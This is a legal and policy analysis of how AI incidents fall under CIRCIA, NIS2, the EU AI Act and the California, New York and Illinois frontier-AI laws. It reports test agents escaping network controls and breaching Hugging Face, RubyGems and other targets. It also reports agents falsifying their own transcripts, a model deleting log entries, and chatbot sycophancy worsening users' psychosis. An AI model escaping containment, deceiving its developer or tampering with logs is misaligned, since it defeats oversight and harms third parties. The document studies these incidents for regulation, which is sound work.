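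A hospital's designation as critical infrastructure does not extend to the developer of the model it uses. NIS2 requires hospitals to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, so a hospital that buys directly from the developer may insist on security terms in the contract. A hospital that buys the model through another software company would have less influence over the developer.

### One agent, several targets

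Critical infrastructure designations depend on the victim, so the same act by the same agent can be classified differently. Suppose an agent gains administrator access to a server and reads the passwords stored there. If the server belongs to DseWiki, the little-used wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, neither CIRCIA nor NIS2 is likely to require a report. If it belongs to a European cloud provider, the company probably has 24 hours to warn its national authority. If it belongs to a 200-bed American hospital, the hospital will have 72 hours to report once CIRCIA takes effect, and its lead agency is the Department of Health and Human Services. If it belongs to a power company on CISA's secret list and the incident is significant, federal agencies must form a coordination group.

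These differences make sense for emergency response, because a hospital needs help sooner than a wiki does. But they are a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is, because an agent may reach a particular target by accident, as Claude did with the US visa form.

NIS2 would probably have required Hugging Face to report its breach quickly, assuming the relevant country had its national law implementing the directive in force. The Commission's thresholds cover *suspected* malicious access that could severely disrupt a company's operations. Hugging Face had good reason to suspect malice, so it would not matter that nobody had told the agents to attack.

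Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by July 16, when it disclosed the breach. Its early warning would have been due by July 17 and its notification by July 19, the day before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. The final report would have been due by about August 19. OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked was not corrected until about a week later, so even a final report filed on time would probably have repeated the mistake.

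OpenAI would have had no duty under NIS2 to report what its agents did to Hugging Face. In the US, Hugging Face probably belongs to the IT sector but is unlikely to be important enough for the secret list.

The Medicare breach falls outside both the US and EU regimes because the victim was an Australian agency. The two regimes could treat a similar breach of an American or European government website differently. The US definition refers to vital systems and assets, and a website that publishes health statistics is hardly vital, even if the insurance scheme behind it is. NIS2 covers whole organisations, and a central government body is normally an essential entity, so a breach of even its least important website can count.

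The European body would still have to decide whether the breach was significant. The agent interrupted no service, but it may have been *capable* of causing severe disruption, depending on what else it could have reached from that server. Services Australia confirmed the weakness a few days after seeing OpenAI's email. Under NIS2, a body in that position would have to judge whether its 24 hours started with the email or with the confirmation.

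The **AI outage** spreads one fault across several sectors. In the US, the lead agency is Health and Human Services for the hospitals, Energy for the grid operator and Homeland Security for the developer. NSM-22 makes CISA responsible for combining information about risks that cross sectors, but this connection may be hard to see in advance, because a map of the physical links between hospitals and the power grid would not show that both use the same model. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, warns that shared AI suppliers can create "common-mode risk", in which otherwise independent organisations fail for the same reason. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can protect itself against the risks.

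If the 20 German hospitals met NIS2's size threshold, they would clearly have to report the incident, because they lost a service they needed and had to postpone operations. The update failed at noon German time on October 14, and the hospitals noticed within minutes. Their early warnings would be due around noon on October 15, their notifications by October 17 and their final reports by about November 17. The hospitals would know what had happened to their patients but would need the developer to explain the root cause.

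The developer's own duty is less certain, even if it counts as a cloud provider. The model kept answering, so the service was not "completely unavailable" in the ordinary sense. A better argument is that the faulty update compromised the integrity of the data the service processed. Such a compromise is significant if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. The faulty update would meet this threshold if it affected every customer, but might not if it affected only a few hospitals.

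The remaining failures are easier to place:

- Some of the espionage campaign's targets, such as chemical manufacturers and financial institutions, were in designated US sectors, but this would give Anthropic no duties.
- The weight theft leaves the developer's systems working, so it does not resemble the loss of infrastructure in the US definition, but NIS2 would require a report if the developer is a cloud provider, because the thief took trade secrets.
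- The internal deception damaged the integrity of some logs but was probably too minor to be significant under NIS2.
- The bioweapon help and the psychological harm compromised no data or service, so they are not incidents under NIS2.
- The small unintended actions included a false tip to a police department and applications to a government website, both in designated US sectors, but the RubyGems packages did more harm to a registry that is probably too small for either CIRCIA or NIS2.

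### The case for designating frontier developers

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the president create an AI sector covering model developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It relies on a test that CISA proposed for new sectors. The criteria are that the sector's parts provide common functions, its disruption would be debilitating, existing rules do not manage its risks adequately, and it would benefit from federal coordination.

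The argument about disruption starts from how widely organisations use AI. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and grid operators use it to predict when equipment needs maintenance. These examples show heavy use, but not that public services would fail without AI. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot can write them without it for a day. Evidence from real AI outages would be more persuasive.

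The group's argument about concentration is stronger. A few companies build the models that many products depend on, so a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their own systems, but none can see threats to the whole industry or defend itself alone against a foreign intelligence service. A lead agency could share threat intelligence, set security standards and put the most important developers on the secret list.

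Two former officials interviewed by CyberScoop expect some form of designation. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, thinks frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or in existing ones. Bob Kolasky, who used to direct CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, expects the same for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and for data centre operators.

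### The case against a separate sector

The objections are mainly to creating a new sector, not to protecting developers. The government considered two other candidates, space and the bioeconomy, and left both out of NSM-22. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough.

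The group replies that other agencies already regulated those industries, whereas no comparable authority oversees AI, and that threats such as the theft of model weights have no parallel elsewhere. This reasonably answers the objection about the bioeconomy. It is less convincing on space, because AI is at least as embedded in other sectors as satellites are, and the group's own case depends on AI being embedded in this way.

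Hayden predicts a bureaucratic turf war over which agency would lead the sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation favours CISA, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have played larger roles in the administration's AI policy. Kolasky warns against adding a sector and requiring it to work like the other 16, which already work in very different ways.

A simpler option is to add individual companies to existing sectors, which Hayden notes the director of CISA can do under ANCHOR-CI. That could bring a handful of frontier developers into the IT sector's councils without a new presidential memorandum or a debate over whether chip makers belong in the same sector. However, it would not give them a lead agency that specialises in AI.

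A new sector would also add less to incident reporting than its supporters suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that designation would make the industry subject to CIRCIA, but the rule would probably cover large developers anyway. Designation also would not require them to report harm their models do to others. If OpenAI had been on the secret list in July 2026, the agents' intrusion into its own research cluster might have received a faster federal response, but the attack on Hugging Face would have been classified the same way.

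## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires the *provider* to report serious incidents, whereas CIRCIA and NIS2 require the organisation harmed by an incident to report it. The provider is roughly the company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name. The Act has one definition of a serious incident but two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators wrote the definition with systems in mind, and it fits models poorly.

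### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident occurs when an AI system has an "incident or malfunctioning" and this "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. In slightly shortened form, the results are:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
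- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened, so a near miss does not count. The list closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. However, the OECD definition refers to "one or more" AI systems and to a series of events, while the Act refers to "an" AI system.

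The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what these words mean. It covers only high-risk systems, but it interprets the same definition that applies to models. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. An incident can cause harm through a person's actions. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the patient's injury counts. If an AI failure makes a hospital divert an ambulance and the patient dies on the longer drive, that death should count too.

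The Commission would limit this to systems that people use as intended, or misuse in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Harm from a user's unexpected error would not count.

### When a disruption is irreversible

The draft sets a fairly low threshold for *serious* disruption of infrastructure, since disruption of "social and economic activities" can be enough, but a very high one for *irreversible* disruption. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct, water contamination, and damage to a power substation that would take years to replace.

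The AI outage is serious but not irreversible, because the developer restores the old version of its model the same day. Even the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 would probably not have counted as irreversible if an AI system had caused it, because technicians eventually repaired the computers. Under the draft, a provider that doesn't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible should file an initial report within two days. But a provider that expects to fix the problem by evening has little reason to think the rule applies.

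The outage might still count as harm to health. The draft's examples of serious harm include a condition that requires a longer stay in hospital, and some patients would have had to stay longer because hospitals postponed their operations. However, a postponed operation is not obviously a condition. The case would be stronger for a patient who got worse while waiting.

### Property and fundamental rights

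Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price, so €900 of damage to a €20,000 machine would not count. The Commission would also consider whether the owner can restore the property and whether the loss affects anyone's livelihood. These tests suit objects that someone bought and can repair, but they are hard to apply to a stolen password or a copied file, which the owner still has.

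The Commission says that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale should be reportable under category (c), although the category lacks the word "serious" and on its face covers any breach of a rights-protecting law, however small. Without this threshold, authorities would receive many reports that needed no action. One of the Commission's examples of a reportable incident is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

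### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists the main high-risk uses, including safety components in transport, exam scoring, tools for hiring and managing workers, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, though a company can build a high-risk system from the same model.

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective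 interests across several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

A developer can see what its model did but not whom it harmed, and Article 73 partly solves this problem. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, called a *deployer*, must immediately inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A hospital that noticed harm from a triage system would have to tell the company that built it, which CIRCIA does not require.

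After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft counts software updates as alterations, so a developer that wants to restore service quickly would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version.

### The cut-back for sectors with their own rules

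If a provider of certain high-risk systems already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 of the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices that contain AI.

The Commission's draft applies this limit to AI that manages infrastructure such as electricity, water and road traffic, because NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive cover those sectors. It also applies the limit to many banks, which have their own EU rules on computer incidents. One of its examples is a system that decides whose electricity to cut when supply is short. The AI Act would require the provider to report discrimination if the system systematically cut off low-income areas, but would not require a report if it blacked out a whole city.

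The draft probably goes further than the law here. Article 73 applies the limit when the *provider* has equivalent reporting duties, whereas the draft bases it on the sector in which the system operates. A software company that sells forecasting tools to grid operators may have no duties under NIS2 itself. On the Commission's reading, it would not have to report a blackout under the AI Act either. The only report would come from the grid operator, which may not know that the software was at fault.

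### In force, with almost nothing to apply to

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26 and took comments until November 7, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

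Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed those rules until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

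As a result, Article 73 is probably in force with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, as the regulation does not state it. Many older systems will remain exempt after that date, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only once its provider significantly changes its design. Providers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption should matter less for products built on frontier models, because developers often replace the underlying models.

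### One system, one event

The main published objection to the draft is that it assumes a single AI system causes a single harmful event. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes this objection and cites two cases in which several systems interacted. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised prices, although nobody had told them to coordinate. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems drove each other's sales and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

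The objection is sound, as the Hugging Face breach shows. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so removing any one of them would probably have made no difference. If each agent is a separate AI system, none of them caused the harm under the draft's test. Treating all 700 as one system would solve this problem, and is reasonable when one company runs them in one test. It would not work for the fuel market, where the algorithms belong to competitors and each may be working as its provider intended.

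Fernández Ashman and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the draft would not clearly cover the espionage campaign, because the attackers divided their work into many harmless-looking tasks for Claude. But Claude was a general-purpose model, not a high-risk system, so the relevant duty is Article 55, which the draft does not cover.

They also point out that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report an incident. The RubyGems attack is a good argument for adding one, since outside researchers connected OpenAI's agents to it four months after it began.

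### Article 55 and general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act. Since August 2025, these providers have had to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

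Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as something that happens with an AI system, but under the Act a model is only one component of a system. If someone copies a model's weights from a server, for example, it is hard to say which AI system has malfunctioned. In an October 2026 article for the Institute for Law & AI, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch trace this mismatch to the Act's history. The original proposal covered only systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added a part on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they reused the existing definition without adapting it.

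The Commission has tried to fill the gap with its own interpretation. Paragraph 103 of its guidelines on general-purpose models, as Bastians and Herbosch quote it, extends serious incidents to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks". *Exfiltration* means copying data out of a secure environment, and *self-exfiltration* means the model copies out its own parameters.

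A similar category appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, but only the Commission enforces the rules on models, and it has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the Code's deadlines, which closely match those in Article 73:

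| Result of the incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not a category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days (2 for a widespread infringement) | 15 days |

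The first report must cover what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the provider has done in response. If the provider doesn't know something, it says so in the report. It sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

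The espionage campaign fits the five-day category well, because Claude took part in successful cyberattacks. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, so its first report would have been due about halfway through that work.

### Is it a breach when the model is the attacker?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Whether it had to is less certain, and the answer depends on several steps.

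None of the four original harms clearly applies. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and Bastians and Herbosch find no public evidence of a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. The remaining harm is harm to property, which they think refers to physical objects. Even if property included data and software, Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and still had the code that the agents copied. The stolen passwords are the best candidate, since Hugging Face could no longer use them safely, but few people would call a password property.

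The breach therefore has to qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. The phrase "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" seems to describe attacks on a model, such as a theft of its weights, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that the word "self-exfiltration" shows that the model can also be the attacker. However, a model that self-exfiltrates is copying out its own weights, so the word does not show that a model's attack on a third party's servers also counts.

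Their argument from the Code is stronger. The Code requires a report if the "involvement" of a signatory's model directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and it does not specify whose computers must be affected. The Code also lists cyberattacks by models among the systemic risks that providers must manage, and it would be odd to require providers to manage the risk of such attacks but not to report one that happens.

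The breach must also be *serious*, a term neither document defines. Bastians and Herbosch point to the number of agents, their escape from controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and the fact that some falsified their own transcripts. These facts concern how dangerous the agents were, not how much Hugging Face lost. Danger is a sensible measure for an authority that supervises models, but a company might reasonably take "serious" to refer first to the damage.

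On the narrower reading, OpenAI might have had to report only the July 19 intrusion into its own research cluster, which harmed no outsiders, and only if that cluster counts as the model's infrastructure. The intrusion that did harm outsiders could have gone unreported.

### Does the exclusion for research and testing apply?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, so the exclusion might cover everything they did. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. However, the Act treats real-world testing as something a company plans, with a document that sets out its objectives, duration and location, so it is hard to classify an accidental escape as real-world testing.

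A better argument against the exclusion is that it protects an activity, such as testing how well a model can hack. Breaking into another company's servers is not part of that activity, even if it happens during a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, similarly told the legal news service MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

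Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exclusion turned out to cover such cases. He asked the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. The Commission had told MLex only that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually, which Lagodinsky said was "not enough for legal certainty."

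A separate exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI could invoke it for its research model, but a company that studies a model partly to improve its products would struggle to show that research was the model's sole purpose.

### Does an unreleased model count?

The rules on models apply to those that a provider places on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying them for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The Act also covers a company's own use of AI systems within the EU, but it has no equivalent provision for models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was a research model never meant for release, so on a literal reading it falls outside the Act.

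The preamble gives the Commission's broader view some support because it implies that some internal use is covered. It exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Courts can use a preamble to help interpret a law, but a preamble cannot create a duty by itself.

The breach falls within the Act more easily through the other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, two days after testing resumed and two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Sol played a smaller part in the attack, but an indirect contribution is enough under both the Act and the Code. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once Sol triggers the duty to report, the report must also cover the research model, because it would hardly contain the "relevant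 information" that Article 55 requires if it left out the model most involved in the attack.

In their view, the Act still covered Sol while OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards. The Act requires providers of these models to carry out adversarial testing, so a model remains within its scope during those tests.

This conclusion is convincing, but it depends on a coincidence. If OpenAI had tested the research model alone, or had released Sol a week later, the same damage might not have been reportable. To close this gap, some legal authors would require a model intended for the EU market to comply from the start of its development, but would delay enforcement until its release. That would help with future commercial models, but not with models that developers intend to keep in-house.

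If OpenAI had to report, its five days would have started when it learned that its model was involved. It linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, so the first report would have been due by July 25. The first update would have been due around August 22, a few days before the outside investigators corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. The AI Office would have received the correction in the next update, a month after the first, unless OpenAI sent it sooner. That is still better than under NIS2, where Hugging Face's final report would have come before the correction.

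### What OpenAI did not report

According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. They suggest this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain.

The RubyGems incident is probably a serious cybersecurity breach on the broader reading, because OpenAI's agents disrupted the registry and tried to steal users' access keys. It is not one on the literal reading, because no physical property was harmed. The Medicare breach is a weaker candidate because the agent did almost no damage. The victim was in Australia, but the definition does not require the harm to happen in the EU.

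OpenAI did send the Commission a report about DseWiki, the German-language wiki, where its agents did less harm than at RubyGems. Severity can't explain that choice. Location might, but it is also possible that OpenAI did not know about RubyGems until researchers exposed it in September. Article 55's duty to "keep track of" incidents does not specify how hard a company has to look for them. On July 31, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

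The Commission has since started asking companies for information instead of waiting for reports. MLex reports that by September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The question about the number of incidents suggests that companies were not reporting all of them.

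Anthropic's small unintended actions, such as the visa applications and the false police tip, are too minor to be serious incidents on either reading.

### Purpose against wording

Nearly all these disputes depend on whether to read Article 55 literally or in light of its purpose. Bastians and Herbosch favour the second reading. Reporting exists so that the AI Office learns about risks that otherwise only the developers can see, and a definition that leaves out most cyberattacks would defeat that aim. The EU's Court of Justice routinely considers a provision's objectives and context as well as its wording. The Code also calls for interpreting its own commitments in light of their purpose, because AI develops so fast.

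The literal reading has more support than they acknowledge. Article 3(49) is a closed list that does not include cybersecurity breaches. Legislators amended other definitions in the same article on July 8, 2026, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, but left this one unchanged. They may have been satisfied with the Commission's interpretation, or they may not have considered the issue.

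Penalties are another reason for caution. A company should be able to tell from the law what it can be fined for, and it is hard to tell from the phrase "serious harm to property" that it covers a break-in that leaves every machine working. The purposive reading is better policy, and a court would probably adopt it for attacks by a released model, since Article 55 would otherwise leave out much of what makes these models dangerous. But it is a weak basis for fining a developer that has not signed the Code.

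Rewarding companies for reporting would avoid some of this argument. Bastians and Herbosch propose a safe harbour like aviation's, which protects people from sanctions if they report incidents. In a softer version, the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor rather than punish them. This would help most with incidents that a company knows about but thinks it can lawfully leave unreported.

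### The weight theft

The Commission uses theft of model weights as its example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so nobody has to interpret "property" or show that the thief has used the copy. The first report would be due between March 9 and March 14, depending on whether the five days start when the developer notices the unusual transfer or when it confirms the theft. CIRCIA's proposed deadline is a few days shorter, but the Code's report would go to an authority that specialises in AI models and would have to identify the stolen model.

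The stolen model is unreleased, so it is unclear whether the developer must report the theft. The exclusion for research and testing should not matter, because stealing a model is not research. But if the duty applies only to models on the EU market, the developer could lose its most dangerous model without having to tell the AI Office, even though it would have to report the theft of an older, weaker model that it already sells.

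The developer's plans for the model may settle the question. If it intended to sell the model in the EU, it arguably had to comply with the Act during development. As act legal notes, the Code's commitments on incidents apply across a model's whole lifecycle, which supports this view. If the developer had decided to keep the model in-house because it was so good at hacking, the argument for reporting would be weaker, even though the danger would be greater.

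The internal deception raises the same problem, since the model that deleted the log entries was also unreleased. Even if the model were on the market, the incident would probably not be reportable, because it caused none of the four harms and losing 40 log entries is not a serious cybersecurity breach.

### The bioweapon help

The model that helps a user plan a biological weapon is on the market, so the Act clearly applies to it. Its safeguards failed, which is a malfunction in any ordinary sense. But it has not led to anything on the list, because nobody has died or fallen ill and the user has made nothing. The Commission's extra category does not cover this case either, because nobody broke into a computer.

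The developer would therefore probably not have to report the case under Article 55. If the user then built the weapon and someone died, the developer would have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. The model's help would count as an indirect cause despite the user's crime, because developers test their models for this kind of misuse and can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

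Bastians and Herbosch want the duty to cover cases in which one of the Code's other systemic risks materialises or materially increases. Those risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They think a purposive reading of the current text could already cover these cases. Such a reading would go further than including cyberattacks, which the Commission's guidelines and the Code both explicitly mention as serious incidents. For weapons, an authority would have to drop the requirement of harm without a similar explicit mention to support it.

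The Code calls for data on near misses only in reports on serious incidents that have already happened. Through such a report, the AI Office might learn that a model had almost helped someone build a weapon, but only if the same model later caused serious harm and the developer saw a connection.

### The psychological harm

The EU definition covers psychological harm better than any of the US rules on cyber incidents do. The Code's 15-day category includes mental as well as physical health. The European Commission's draft counts a psychological disease as serious if it keeps a person from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. Psychosis that put a user in hospital would meet that test, and a suicide would fall under the ten-day rule for deaths.

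It is less clear that these cases involve an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions may be doing what its training rewarded, and for most users the same agreeableness causes no trouble. But the draft's examples of incidents include "unexpected system behaviour", which is probably broad enough to cover a model that encourages a suicidal teenager.

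Causation is the harder problem. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to a death is enough to require a report. The parents' lawsuit over their 16-year-old son's suicide includes a record of what ChatGPT wrote, which might seem to meet that standard. OpenAI denies responsibility, and a company in its position would hesitate to report a suspicion to a regulator while disputing it in court, even if the report is not formally an admission. The AI Office could reduce this conflict by accepting reports that describe an allegation without endorsing it.

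The standard doesn't capture harm that can be detected only as a pattern across many users. Suppose again that ChatGPT made 1% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania worse. OpenAI might be able to establish this by comparing large numbers of conversations. But for any one of those users, the chance that ChatGPT had made them worse would be only 1%, far below the "more probable" standard in the Commission's draft. OpenAI could therefore be almost certain that ChatGPT had seriously harmed thousands of people without being required to report any individual case.

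The Code lets providers group similar incidents into one report, but only if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. If a pattern takes months of data to detect, the provider will nearly always miss a 15-day deadline counted from the first user's incident.

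## Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted an incident rule specifically for frontier AI. The first was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike CIRCIA, it requires the developer to report, and unlike the EU AI Act, it clearly applies to models that are never released. But it mostly requires reports of deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and few of the nine failures were that severe.

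### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online collection of AI laws, lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
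2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

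- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Summaries of the law disagree about whether property damage can make a weight theft reportable. Under the first category, only death or bodily injury counts. Property damage counts only under the second category, and only above $1 billion. The statute includes intangible property, so the theft of weights worth $2 billion could meet that threshold. But the second category also requires the model to have done something on a list, and an ordinary theft doesn't meet this requirement because a person takes the weights. A model that copied out its own weights would fit better, because it would be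 evading its developer's control.

The thresholds also differ by type of incident. A weight theft or loss of control is reportable if it injures one person, but a model's help with a weapon is reportable only if more than 50 people are hurt or killed. If a user made a biological weapon with a model's help and killed 30 people, the developer might have nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights and the model stayed under control. An official could argue that the risk had materialised on a smaller scale, although the definition of the risk includes the 50-person threshold.

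### What a developer must report, and when

Under section 22757.13, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule offers limited protection because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. In three of the four categories, someone has already suffered harm by then, so the rule mainly helps when the harm is continuing. A developer that learns of an imminent attack before anyone is hurt does not have to warn anyone under this rule, unless the model also deceived the developer.

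The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for regular updates and a root-cause analysis.

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal on the website of the state's cybersecurity centre. Cal OES also invites members of the public to submit reports there, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but it has to review only those from developers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary each year.

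Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries may turn out to be more informative than incident reports, because they could describe failures that are not critical safety incidents. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the assessments, so a company that assesses its risks less closely will have less to summarise.

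### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026). An event that falls outside California's definition therefore also falls outside the other two.

The states' reporting procedures differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 probably takes effect the same day, the default for Illinois laws passed in the spring of 2026. California's law was therefore the only one of the three in force during the Hugging Face breach.

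The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a much broader trigger than the final law. It also covered thefts of model weights, failures of a developer's controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

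### The Hugging Face breach in July

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July 2026, when little more than OpenAI's first account was public.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might have just used every available means to complete the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide their actions. The statute does not define deception. If the word requires an intention to mislead, a developer would have to decide what its agents intended before it knew whether to file a report.

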